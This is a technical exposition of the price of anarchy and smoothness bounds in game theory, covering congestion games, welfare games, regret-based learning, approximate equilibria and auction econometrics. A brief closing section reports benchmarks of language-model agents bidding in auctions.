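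If we multiply the inequality by a, add b·y to the left side and at least as much to the right, and sum over all resources, we find that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The bound is then (5/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 5/2.

Three players are enough to reach the bound. The game has six resources, h₁, h₂, h₃, g₁, g₂ and g₃, and the cost of a resource to each user equals the number of players using it. Player i can use either hᵢ and gᵢ or the other two h's and gᵢ₊₁, where g₄ means g₁. Player 1, for example, chooses between {h₁, g₁} and {h₂, h₃, g₂}.

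If all three choose the shorter list, no two players share a resource and each has cost 2. The total of 6 is optimal, because every player must use at least two resources. If all three choose the longer list, each h has two users and each g has one, so each player has cost 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the total is 15. Suppose player 1 moves to h₁ and g₁. Players 2 and 3 are both on h₁, so her cost there would be 3, and player 3 is on g₁, so her cost there would be 2. Her total would still be 5, so she has no reason to move, and neither do the others. The ratio of the two totals is 15/6 = 5/2.

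The bound is exact here because every line of the proof holds with equality. The inequality for whole numbers is an equality when y is 1 and z is 1 or 2, and these are the only loads that occur. In the two-driver network, the third line is far from an equality. Smoothness bounds the sum of the deviation costs by 49 minutes, but the actual sum is 31. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the equilibrium total is at most 60 minutes, while the actual total is 28.

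Christodoulou and Koutsoupias extend the example to any larger number of players. With two players, the worst ratio is 2. If all N players must choose from the same list of strategies, the worst ratio is (5N − 2)/(2N + 1), which is 13/7 for three players and approaches 5/2 as N grows.

### How fragile the worst equilibrium is

The players in the example stay in the bad equilibrium although each could leave it without doing worse. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any congestion game attaining the worst ratio for its class, with or without tolls, every player is indifferent between her equilibrium strategy and her strategy in the optimum.

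They measure how firmly players prefer the equilibrium by a stability margin S. S is the sum of what each player would lose by switching alone to their strategy in the optimum, divided by the equilibrium cost. Without tolls, the summed costs of deviating are then (1 + S) · C(s), and substituting this into the three-line proof for affine costs gives a ratio of at most 5/(2 + 3S). A margin of one third lowers the bound from 2.5 to about 1.67. In the two-driver network, S is 3/28 and the bound falls only to 2.15, so a firm preference for the equilibrium explains little of why that network does so much better than the worst case. For some cost functions, a linear program by Hill and colleagues gives a tighter bound than smoothness.

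In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove that the pure equilibria attaining the tight bounds are unstable. Under natural learning dynamics, in which players gradually shift towards lower-cost strategies, play converges to these equilibria only from a negligible set of starting points.

The three-player game shows why. If exactly one of the other players uses her shorter list, using the shorter list lowers player 1's cost by 2, and if both do, it lowers her cost by 4. The shorter list is never worse for player 1, and it is strictly better unless both others are certain to choose the longer one. A small chance that one player uses her shorter list is therefore enough to make the bad equilibrium unravel. The 5/2 bound is correct as a worst case over all equilibria, but it would be a poor forecast for this game.

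### Unequal players, steeper costs and other objectives

If players differ in size, as trucks and cars do, the worst ratio for affine costs rises slightly, to 2.618. Awerbuch and colleagues multiply each player's equilibrium inequality by her size before adding, so that the total counts each unit of traffic equally. The mixed terms now contain products of equilibrium and optimal loads. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these products add up to at most √(C(s) · C(s\*)), and what remains is at most C(s\*). So

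C(s) ≤ √(C(s) · C(s\*)) + C(s\*).

Dividing by C(s\*) and writing x for the square root of the ratio gives x² ≤ x + 1, so x is at most the golden ratio, 1.618, and the price of anarchy is at most its square. The same calculation applies to players of equal size, but the loads are then whole numbers, which lowers the bound to 2.5.

The worst ratio is much larger when costs rise more steeply. For polynomial costs of degree p, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias use the same deviations with a different inequality between the loads, and find a worst ratio that grows almost as fast as pᵖ.

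Like the load of the busiest link, the cost of the worst-off player is not a sum, and it can be far higher in equilibrium than in the optimum. One instance of a game described by Christodoulou and Koutsoupias has 91 players. Player 1 must use ten particular resources. Each of the other 90 can use ten resources of her own or just one of player 1's. If they all use their own, every player has a cost of 10. There is also an equilibrium in which nine others use each of player 1's resources. Their costs are still 10 each, so they have no reason to switch, but player 1's cost is now 100. The total rises only from 910 to 1,000, while the highest cost rises tenfold. In general, the ratio of the highest cost in equilibrium to the highest cost in the optimum can grow as the square root of the number of players.

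### Many small drivers

In a city, no single driver has a noticeable effect on traffic. The economist Arthur Cecil Pigou described the standard example in 1920. A wide road always takes one hour, and a narrow one takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so in equilibrium all drivers take it and each needs an hour. If half took the wide road, the other half would need only 30 minutes and the average would be 45 minutes, so the equilibrium average is 4/3 times as long.

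Awerbuch and colleagues credit Roughgarden and Tardos with the proof that no network with affine delays does worse than this, however complicated it is, as long as each driver controls a negligible share of the traffic. The recipe proves it quickly. Let z be the equilibrium traffic on a road and y the optimal traffic. A driver who switches to her optimal route adds nothing noticeable to the roads on it, so she finds the load z there, where a large player would have found z + 1. For the part of the delay that depends on traffic, the comparison is now

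yz ≤ y² + z²/4,

which holds because (y − z/2)² cannot be negative. The fixed part of the delay satisfies the same comparison trivially. The game therefore satisfies the smoothness inequality with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, and the bound is 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3. Equality needs y to be half of z, as on Pigou's narrow road. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, takes another route to the same bound, by reducing the general problem to instances that resemble Pigou's.

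The "+1" that separates the two comparisons accounts for the whole difference between 4/3 and 5/2. A large player who considers switching to her strategy in the optimum has to count the congestion she would add there. This makes the deviation less attractive, so worse outcomes can be equilibria.

### Payoffs instead of costs

For payoffs the inequalities turn round. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the payoffs from deviating to s\* always add up to at least λ · W(s\*) − μ · W(s), where W is welfare. At an equilibrium, the players' own payoffs add up to at least as much, so

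W(s) ≥ λ · W(s\*) − μ · W(s),

and the equilibrium achieves at least a fraction λ/(1 + μ) of optimal welfare. The argument does not require the players to receive all the welfare. It is enough that their payoffs add up to no more than W, so some of the benefit may go to people outside the game, such as customers.

Adrian Vetta's valid utility games are an important case. In one example, firms choose where to open shops, and welfare depends only on which locations have a shop. Opening more shops never lowers welfare, but welfare has diminishing returns, meaning that a new location adds no more to a large set of locations than to a smaller set within it. Each firm earns at least what its presence adds to welfare, and the firms together earn no more than the total welfare.

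Roughgarden recasts Vetta's proof as a smoothness argument. If firm i deviates to its optimal locations s\*ᵢ, it earns at least what those locations add to the ones its rivals occupy. By diminishing returns, that is at least what s\*ᵢ would add to a larger set, made up of all the equilibrium locations together with the optimal locations of firms 1 to i − 1. Now add these increments from the first firm to the last. They build up from the equilibrium locations to the equilibrium and optimal locations combined, so their sum is the value of the combined set minus W(s). The combined set is worth at least W(s\*), so

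Σᵢ uᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ W(s\*) − W(s).

Both λ and μ are 1, and every equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimal welfare.

An example with two firms and two towns attains the bound of one half. Each town is worth 1. Firm 2 can open only in town A, while firm 1 can choose either town, and if both are in A, all the customers go to firm 1. Firm 1 earns 1 in either town, so it is an equilibrium for firm 1 to choose A, where firm 2 earns nothing and welfare is 1. If firm 1 chose town B, welfare would be 2. As in the worst congestion games, the player who could move the outcome to the optimum is indifferent between moving and staying.

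### Firms that rely on the same ranking

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, apply the recipe to a market where several firms each want to hire one person from a common pool. Each candidate is worth the same to every firm, but no firm knows how much. Each firm chooses a source for its ranking of the candidates, such as an algorithm that other firms also use or its own evaluator. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. Firms that use the same algorithm have the same list, so those that hire later have to go further down it.

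In 2021 Manish Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg (not the Kleinberg of the 2026 paper) showed that the more accurate algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the others do, even though the firms would hire better people overall if each used its less accurate evaluator. They left open how much this could reduce welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that an equilibrium always achieves at least half of the highest welfare possible with the available sources.

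For a given order of firms, each firm hires some candidate in the optimum. In the equilibrium, when the firm's turn comes, either an earlier firm has taken that candidate or she is still available. The taken candidates all have jobs in the equilibrium, so together they are worth at most W(s), and the available ones are worth at least W(s\*) − W(s). A firm that deviates to its optimal source of advice, and whose candidate is available, hires either her or someone higher on the list. If a higher place on the list does not indicate a worse candidate, the deviations earn at least W(s\*) − W(s) in total, and the game is (1, 1)-smooth.

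A candidate who was taken in the optimum but is free in the equilibrium might be free because they are weak. Kleinberg and colleagues rule this out by requiring each source to be stochastically consistent. This means that for any two candidates and any two places on the list, with everyone else's place fixed, the better candidate is at least as likely to have the higher place as the lower one. Rankings by scores with independent Gaussian errors satisfy this condition, as do several other standard models.

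In their worst case, one candidate is worth 1, another slightly less, and a huge number of others nothing. One shared algorithm always ranks the best candidate first and orders the rest at random. Another puts the two valuable candidates somewhere in the first n places, where n is the number of firms. If all the firms use the second algorithm, together they hire both valuable candidates. But if all use the first, each has a 1/n chance of being first in line and hiring the best candidate, and this is an equilibrium because a firm that switched would do slightly worse. With 100 firms, the runner-up can be worth about 0.98, so the equilibrium achieves only a little over half of the optimum.

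Without consistency, the guarantee fails. Kleinberg and colleagues construct rankings for which the equilibrium welfare with 100 firms is 100 and the optimum is about 5,050, even though every firm has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Smaller violations weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the correct order of two candidates is at least 0.9 times as likely as the wrong one, the guaranteed fraction falls from 0.5 to about 0.45.

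### Whose units to add up

Adding up players' payoffs assumes that a unit of payoff counts the same whoever receives it. The equilibrium inequalities don't need this assumption. If one player's payoffs all triple, or all rise by 10, the same deviations are profitable as before, so the equilibria don't change. But the sum does change, and tripling can also change which outcome maximizes it.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give an example whose figures fit the following prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 4 and the other gets 1. Defecting is better whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium has a total payoff of 4, which is 2/3 of the optimal total of 6. Measuring the first player's payoffs in units a third as large changes nobody's incentives,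 but it raises the equilibrium total to 6 + 2 = 8 and the optimal total to 12 + 1 = 13, reached when only the first player defects. The fraction drops to 8/13.

Adding constants to the costs can have a worse effect. Suppose that every player in the three-player congestion game receives a refund of 1.9 whatever she does. Each player's cost falls from 5 to 3.1 in equilibrium and from 2 to 0.1 at the optimum, which raises the ratio from 2.5 to 31. Piliouras and colleagues prove more generally that if the fixed part b of an affine cost may be negative, the price of anarchy is unbounded, even with two players who have two strategies each and costs that stay positive at every load that can occur. The 5/2 theorem therefore requires costs to have a meaningful zero as well as a common unit.

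Shilov and colleagues respond by changing the measure of welfare. They first subtract each player's payoff in a baseline outcome where she obtains nothing, which removes the constants. Then they multiply the resulting surpluses instead of adding them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the product is 4 in the equilibrium and 9 in the optimum. Tripling one player's payoff changes these to 12 and 27, but their ratio remains 4/9. In general, they use a weighted geometric mean, W(s) = Πᵢ πᵢ(s)^pᵢ, where πᵢ is player i's surplus and the weights pᵢ add up to 1.

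The smoothness condition changes to match. A game is (Λ, λ)-multiplicatively smooth if, for every two outcomes s and s\*,

Πᵢ πᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)^pᵢ ≥ (1/Λ) · W(s\*)^λ · W(s)^(1−λ),

with Λ at least 1 and λ above 0 and at most 1. At a pure equilibrium each player's surplus is at least what her deviation would give her, so W(s) is at least the product on the left. Dividing by W(s)^(1−λ) and taking the λ-th root shows that the equilibrium achieves at least a fraction Λ^(−1/λ) of the optimum. The proof has the same steps as before, with products in place of sums.

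Shilov and colleagues work this out for games in which each player picks one resource and her payoff falls as the load on it rises. If the payoff is a sum of terms that fall no faster than 1/xᵖ, where x is the load, the equilibrium achieves at least a fraction 1/2ᵖ of the optimum. For payoffs inversely proportional to load, the guarantee is therefore one half. The weights in this result are the players' sizes.

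The new measure has drawbacks. Every surplus must be strictly positive, so a bidder who loses an auction and gets nothing would make the whole product zero. Multiplication also fixes how gains and losses trade off between players. With equal weights, raising one player's surplus from 1 to 2 offsets cutting another's from 100 to 50. Where payoffs have a natural common unit, such as minutes on the road or money in an auction, most people would rather add them, and the scaling objection has little force. It matters more when payoffs are only numbers that represent each player's preferences. Even then, somebody has to choose the weights pᵢ, so the new measure still requires a judgment about how much each player counts.

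## What the deviation may depend on

A seller has to know her rival's price to undercut it, whereas a driver can switch to her route in the optimum without knowing where anyone else is driving. The less a player has to know to carry out a deviation, the more kinds of behaviour the resulting bound covers.

A small congestion game from Roughgarden shows why. Four players each choose one of six resources, and each player's cost is the number of players on their resource. The lowest possible total cost is 4, when everyone chooses a different resource.

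If two players share a resource, then at least three resources are empty, and either player could cut her cost from 2 to 1 by moving to one of them. So no players share a resource in a pure equilibrium, and every pure equilibrium is optimal. To deviate to an empty resource, a player must know where the others are.

Now suppose that each player rolls a die to choose her resource. Each resource then has, on average, half of one other player on it, so every choice has an expected cost of 1.5 and no deviation lowers her expected cost. The expected total cost in this mixed equilibrium is 6, which is 3/2 of the optimum. Some resources are always empty, but no player can tell in advance which ones.

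A player can also deviate by rolling the die. Wherever the other three players are, she joins each of them with probability 1/6, so her expected cost is 1 + 3/6 = 1.5. She needs no information to deviate this way, so no player's expected cost exceeds 1.5 in any equilibrium, pure or mixed. Moving to an empty resource gives the better bound of 1, but only for pure equilibria.

Roughgarden and colleagues distinguish three levels of information in auctions. In the table, each row also covers everything in the rows above it.

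| What the deviation uses | Example in a first-price auction | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| The others' actual actions | Bid just above the highest rival bid | Pure Nash equilibria |
| The optimum, which may depend on everyone's type | Bid half your value for the item you get in the best allocation, and zero for the rest | Mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, and players who learn to keep their regret low |
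| Only the player's own type | Bid half your value for the only item | Bayes-Nash equilibria, even if types are correlated |

To see what the first row gives, take a single item and bidders who know each other's values. In a pure equilibrium with price p, the bidder with the highest value v could win by bidding slightly more than p, so she earns at least v − p. Adding the seller's revenue p gives a welfare of at least v, the optimum. But if the others' bids are random, she doesn't know the price in advance and can't bid just above it. She can still bid v/2, which earns her at least v/2 − p whatever p turns out to be, but adding the revenue then guarantees a welfare of only v/2, half the optimum.

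With several items, a bidder must also know which item to bid on, which depends on the others' values. If types are independent, she can substitute random draws for those values, which extends the second row to Bayes-Nash equilibria. If types are correlated, she can infer something about her rivals' bids from her own value, and the substitution fails. Roughgarden and colleagues cite auctions that satisfy the condition in the second row but lose an increasing share of welfare under correlated values as the numbers of bidders and items grow.

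### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

In a mixed equilibrium, the players randomize independently. The two weaker kinds of equilibrium in the table allow their choices to be linked. A mediator draws an outcome s from a distribution σ that everybody knows, and privately tells each player her part of it. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by doing something else after hearing her recommendation. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by committing to one fixed strategy before the draw:

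E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i and every fixed alternative s′ᵢ.

Roughgarden illustrates both with the game of four players and six resources. Suppose the mediator always puts two players on one resource and one player on each of two others, choosing the resources and the players at random. A player who hears her recommendation will share her resource with probability 1/2, so following it costs her 1.5 on average. On average, 2.5 of the other three players are on the remaining five resources, spread evenly, so moving to any of those also costs her 1.5. The outcome is therefore a correlated equilibrium. It is not a mixed equilibrium, because players who randomize independently will sometimes all land on the same resource.

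Now the resources are numbered 0 to 5, and the mediator uses {0, 2, 4} or {1, 3, 5} with equal probability. A player sent to resource 2 knows that the odd resources are empty and would move to one of them, so this is not a correlated equilibrium. But a player who must commit to a resource before the draw will find one other player there on average if its set comes up, and nobody if it doesn't. Counting herself, the expected number of players on her resource is again 1.5, the same as if she followed the mediator, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

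Every pure equilibrium is a mixed one, every mixed equilibrium is correlated, and every correlated equilibrium is coarse correlated. Nash equilibria are hard to find in general, but a computer can find a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game by solving a system of linear inequalities. The coarse correlated equilibria of this game are the probability distributions over its 1,296 outcomes that satisfy 24 such inequalities, one for each player and resource. Correlated equilibria have to satisfy 120, because each resource recommended to a player has to be compared with the other five.

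### The extension theorem

Roughgarden's extension theorem states that a smoothness bound, λ/(1 − μ), holds for every coarse correlated equilibrium and not just for pure ones. The proof is the three-line argument with expectations over the outcome s:

E[C(s)] = Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(s)]
 ≤ Σᵢ E[Cᵢ(s\*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)]
 ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · E[C(s)].

The second line applies the coarse correlated condition once per player, which works because s\*ᵢ does not depend on what the mediator draws. The third line applies smoothness to each outcome that might be drawn and takes the average, so smoothness must hold at every outcome. In both of the mediator's schemes, two players share a resource in every outcome, so none of the outcomes the mediator draws is a pure equilibrium.

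The 5/2 bound for affine congestion games therefore also holds for mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, as does the guarantee of one half in Vetta's games.

A proof that relies on other deviations may give a better bound for pure equilibria, but that bound need not extend to mixed equilibria. For example, if each player chooses one resource from the same list and costs are affine, the worst ratio for pure equilibria is 4/3. Smoothness bounds also apply to mixed equilibria, and the die-rolling equilibrium has a ratio of 3/2, so no smoothness argument can prove 4/3. Network formation games are not smooth, although researchers have bounded their pure equilibria in other ways.

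### Players who learn

Coarse correlated equilibrium may look artificial, since most games have no mediator. But players who adapt to experience can end up in one without any coordination. In a game that players repeat for T rounds, player i's regret is the difference between her average cost and the average cost of the best fixed strategy, given what the others did:

Rᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ) − min over s′ᵢ of (1/T) Σₜ Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, sᵗ₋ᵢ).

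If every player's regret is at most zero, the empirical distribution of past outcomes is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, proposed measuring a game's outcome assuming that players keep their regret low, without assuming any equilibrium. The price of total anarchy compares the worst average outcome of such play with the optimum. They proved that it matches the value for Nash equilibria in both affine congestion games (5/2) and Vetta's games (one half).

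Smoothness gives the general version. In each round, the costs of deviating to s\* add up to at most λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(sᵗ). Averaged over the rounds, player i's actual cost exceeds the cost of always playing s\*ᵢ by at most Rᵢ. So

average of C(sᵗ) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s\*) + (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/(1 − μ),

where k is the number of players. With 100 drivers, affine delays and a regret of 0.1 minutes each, the last term is 15 minutes. The drivers' average delay is then at most 5/2 times the optimal average plus 0.15 minutes.

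The inequality holds even if play never settles down. The four players could cycle forever through the 72 outcomes in which the mediator uses only odd or only even resources. None would have any regret, though two of them would share a resource in every round. They would have internal regret, however, because a player who had replaced resource 2 with resource 3 every time she chose it would have cut her average cost in those rounds from 1.5 to 1. If players keep internal regret low as well, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium.

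Simple algorithms guarantee low regret whatever the other players do. A standard one gives each strategy a weight and picks strategies with probability proportional to weight. After each round, it lowers each strategy's weight according to the cost that strategy would have had. The player doesn't need to forecast the others' behaviour, and her average regret over T rounds shrinks roughly as 1/√T. This largely answers the objection that players cannot be expected to find an equilibrium that no computer can find.

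Assuming low regret still excludes some equilibria of repeated games. Two sellers who keep their price at 10 by threatening a price war each earn 400 a day. Against the rival's recorded prices, a fixed price of 9.99 would have earned 799, so each has a regret of 399 a day. Neither wants to deviate, because the rival would react, but regret is calculated with the rival's past prices held fixed. So the theorem covers players who adapt to past play, but not players who sustain an equilibrium through threats.

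A fixed deviation may still use the record of what the others did. Blum and colleagues show this with souvenir sellers who choose a location each day. Suppose ten sellers share 90 tourists, and each tourist buys from the first stand on his way. If one seller is removed from an equilibrium, the other nine share all 90 sales, so one of them sells at least 10. The removed seller could have copied that rival's location and split the sales there, so she must already be selling at least 5 in the equilibrium.

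If the sellers move every day, the best rival to copy also changes, so copying him is no longer a fixed strategy. Blum and colleagues consider a location drawn at random from all those her rivals used during the whole period. Suppose the nine rivals from Monday and the nine from Tuesday all shared the 90 tourists on one day. A seller who replaced one of these 18 at random would sell 5 on average. If she took a Monday location, removing the other Monday sellers could not reduce her sales, and it would leave her facing only Tuesday's rivals. The same argument works for a Tuesday location against Monday's rivals. Averaged over all pairs of days, the random location therefore sells at least 5 a day, so some fixed location does too. A seller without regret therefore averages at least 5 a day whatever her rivals do, even if they are trying to harm her.

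In Vetta's games the guarantee also holds when some players behave arbitrarily. Blum and colleagues prove that, however many of these players join, average welfare is still at least half of what the low-regret players could have achieved on their own.

The guarantee weakens if the objective is not a sum of the players' costs. Suppose 100 players with one unit of traffic each use 100 links. In every round, ten players chosen at random crowd onto one random link, and the other 90 each have a link to themselves. A player's average cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Always using the same link would have cost her 1.99 on average, so no player has any regret. Yet the busiest link carries 10 units, while the optimum is 1. If the players chose links independently and at random, which is a Nash equilibrium, the busiest link would carry a little over 4 on average. Blum and colleagues prove that with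 n links the ratio of the busiest link's load to the optimum can grow in proportion to √n, much faster than the log n / log log n for Nash equilibria. With two links, both worst-case ratios are 3/2.

### Approximate equilibria

Real players may not bother to switch for a small gain. Call an outcome an ε-equilibrium if no player can reduce her cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε, so that

Cᵢ(s) ≤ (1 + ε) · Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ.

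The proof then needs only one extra factor:

C(s) ≤ (1 + ε) · [λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s)].

If μ(1 + ε) is below 1, solving for C(s) gives

C(s) ≤ (1 + ε)λ / (1 − μ(1 + ε)) · C(s\*).

For affine congestion games, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by 3 turns it into

5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε), for ε below 2.

Roughgarden's 2015 manuscript gives the numerator as 5 − 5ε, which must be a misprint because it would make the bound zero at ε = 1. *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, 2008) gives the correct numerator.

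With ε = 0.1 the bound is 2.89 instead of 2.5, so players who ignore savings of up to a tenth can raise the worst case by about 16%. The stability margin S measures how strongly players prefer an equilibrium, and substituting S = −ε/(1 + ε) into its bound, 5/(2 + 3S), gives the same formula in terms of ε.

Christodoulou and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for ε up to 1/3. Their example is the three-player game with resources h and g that attains 5/2, except that each g now costs (1 − 3ε)/(1 + 2ε) per user, which is 0.583 for ε = 0.1. In the bad outcome each player's cost is 4.58. Switching would reduce it to 4.17, which is exactly the factor of 1.1 that she is willing to ignore. Her cost in the optimum is 1.58, so the ratio is 2.89.

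For larger ε, the values of λ and μ that are best for exact equilibria are no longer the best ones. Between ε = 1/3 and ε = 5/4, Christodoulou and colleagues use

y(z + 1) ≤ (11/5)y² + (1/5)z²

in place of the earlier inequality for whole numbers. With λ = 11/5 and μ = 1/5, the bound is 11(1 + ε)/(4 − ε), which is again exact. At ε = 1 it is 7.33, while the first formula gives 10. If each driver controls a negligible share of the traffic, the corresponding bound is 4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε) for ε up to 1, or 1.52 for ε = 0.1.

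### Inferring values from bids

In the arguments so far, the analyst knows the payoffs and bounds the behaviour. In real auctions, the bids are on record but the bidders' values are private, so the analyst uses the same inequalities to restrict what the values can be.

Search engines auction advertising space every time someone searches. In the usual format, the generalized second-price auction, the search engine ranks advertisers by their bid multiplied by a score. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks on her ad, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept her position. Economists have usually inferred advertisers' values by assuming the bids are in equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that advertisers have low regret.

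For example, suppose an advertiser's bids brought her 100 clicks for $60 over a week. The analyst reruns the auctions with other bids and finds that a higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for $90, and a lower one 80 clicks for $40. If she has no regret, the 20 extra clicks were not worth the extra $30, so her value per click is at most $1.50. The lower bid would have saved $20 but lost 20 clicks, which must have been worth at least that much to her, so her value is at least $1. If her regret could be as high as $5, the range widens to between $0.75 and $1.75.

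In general, each alternative bid b′ gives one inequality,

v · ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε,

where v is her value per click, ΔP and ΔC are the changes in clicks and payments, and ε is her regret. The pairs (v, ε) that satisfy all of them form a convex set, which the analyst can calculate from the auction records. If it contains no pair with ε = 0, no constant value would make her bids free of regret. For a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value that makes her regret smallest relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned.

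"Econometrics for Learning Agents" applied its method to one week of data from Microsoft's search engine Bing, covering nine advertisers' accounts in the same industry that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. Advertisers typically bid about 60% of their estimated value. For about 30% of an account's listings, each of which pairs an ad with a search term, the smallest possible regret was about zero or negative. (An advertiser has negative regret if her changing bids did better than any fixed bid would have.) For the other 70%, the smallest possible regret was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

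Nekipelov and colleagues interpret the larger regrets as a sign that the software was still learning. The true regrets could be even larger, because the method selects the value that makes each advertiser's bidding look best. The method also assumes that a click is worth the same to an advertiser all week.

The value with the smallest regret is usually unique. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied a version of the method to 120 bidders in an experiment. For 119 of them, a single value gave the smallest total regret. For the other, all values from 49 to 52 tied.

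To bound welfare, the analyst does not even need to estimate values. Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, start from the price τ(z) that a bidder would have to pay per unit to win with probability z, given how the others bid. In equilibrium, her expected payoff u is at least z(v − τ(z)) for every z. If her payoff is low compared with her value, τ(z) must therefore be high, which means that she faces strong competition. Let T be the average of τ(z) over all z from 0 to 1. In a first-price auction for one item, this is the expected highest bid of her rivals. Averaging the inequalities gives, for any positive μ,

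u + T/μ ≥ v · (1 − e^(−μ))/μ.

Let μ be the largest T among the bidders, divided by the seller's revenue. Then T/μ is at most the revenue for every bidder. Adding the inequalities for the bidders who should have won shows that welfare, which is total payoffs plus revenue, is at least (1 − e^(−μ))/μ of the optimum. The bid records determine both T and the revenue. The guarantee is 63% when μ is 1 and 79% when μ is 0.5. With several advertising positions, each bidder's T is weighted by the clicks the bidder would get, and the numerator of μ is the largest total of these weighted T's over all assignments of bidders to positions.

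Hoy and colleagues calculated this for eleven search phrases on Bing over one week, testing every alternative bid in whole cents. The guarantee was between 78% and 83% of the optimum for nine phrases, and 51% and 32% for the other two. They describe the average as about 80%, but the plain average of the eleven figures is 73%. The theoretical guarantee for this type of auction is about 34% if the search engine's scores equal the ads' click probabilities, and there is none otherwise. Bing's scores differed from the click probabilities, so theory alone gave no guarantee for these auctions.

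The method assumes that the bids come from a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The regrets of up to 40% in the other Bing study make this doubtful. But if every bidder earns at least a fraction 1 − δ of what her best deviation would earn, the same proof still gives 1 − δ times the original guarantee. With δ = 0.2, a guarantee of 80% falls to 64%.

### Language models as bidders

Companies are now building language-model agents to bid and set prices, and nothing in how these models choose a bid guarantees low regret. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested earlier models, including GPT-4, in repeated games and in prediction problems with changing losses. In most cases total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so average regret shrank, but in some simple cases GPT-4 did not achieve this. They therefore proposed a training objective that penalizes regret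 directly, and proved that for a very simple network, minimizing this objective can produce a known low-regret algorithm.

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) measures newer models in simulated auctions where they compete for customers against bots that adapt to the models' past behaviour. It compares each model's profit with what an oracle would have earned by playing optimally against the responses the model provoked from the bots. The best model without special adaptation, Gemini 3.1 Pro, earned 31% of the oracle's profit, and Claude Opus 4.6 earned 29.5%. The benchmark splits the shortfall into profit from auctions the model lost but the oracle would have won, and margin the model gave up in auctions it won. Several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, fell short mostly by losing auctions. The two Claude models with the highest profits, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, fell short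 about equally in both ways.

These figures can't be used in the extension theorem, because the theorem measures regret against the best single strategy for all rounds, while the oracle can choose the best bid for each round separately. A model could fall far short of the oracle and still have low regret in the theorem's sense. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, a November 2026 study of small reasoning models, tests models on an easier task, giving them a forecast of the competition and scoring their bids against the exact best bid, so rivals' reactions play no part.

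Whether bidding software can keep regret low also depends on the setting. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026) presents a negative result for repeated second-price auctions in which several bidders adjust pacing multipliers, which scale all of a bidder's bids up or down. The paper measures regret against the best result a bidder could have had in hindsight, given the multipliers the others used. The repeated version of the extension theorem still holds in such a market, but it guarantees little if the bidders' regrets stay large.

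## How the deviating bid sets the bound in a single-item auction

Solving a first-price auction gets hard as soon as the bidders differ. Suppose a weak bidder has a value uniform between 0 and 1, and a strong bidder a value uniform between 0 and 2. Roughgarden and colleagues give the equilibrium that the economist William Vickrey studied in 1961:

weak bidder: (4/(3v)) · (1 − √(1 − 3v²/4))
strong bidder: (4/(3v)) · (√(1 + 3v²/4) − 1)

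Each bidder's highest bid is 2/3, made at their highest possible value. The weak bidder faces stiffer competition, so she bids closer to her value. With a value of 0.8 she bids 0.465, which beats a strong bidder with any value up to 1.11. The item therefore goes to the bidder who values it less whenever the strong bidder's value is between 0.8 and 1.11. Across all values of the weak bidder, the bidder with the lower value wins one auction in twelve, which reduces expected welfare to about 2% below the optimum.

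That calculation covers only one pair of distributions. The analyst needs a deviation to bound how much welfare a first-price auction could lose with any number of bidders and any values.

### Three deviating bids

Let v be the value of the bidder who values the item most, and let p, her critical bid, be the highest bid among her rivals. Welfare is the sum of the bidders' payoffs and the seller's revenue, which is the highest bid and so at least p. No bidder's equilibrium payoff is negative, because anyone can bid zero. If the bidder with value v has a deviation that earns at least λv − p, her equilibrium payoff is at least that much, so welfare is at least λv. The analyst therefore wants a deviating bid whose payoff plus p is high for every p.

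The deviation to a bid just above p proves full efficiency, as in the last section, but only for pure equilibria with known values. For example, if Alice's value is 1 and Bob's is 2, then in every pure equilibrium both bid the same amount, between 1 and 2, and Bob wins the tie. The result cannot extend to uncertain values, because Vickrey's equilibrium loses 2% of the optimal welfare.

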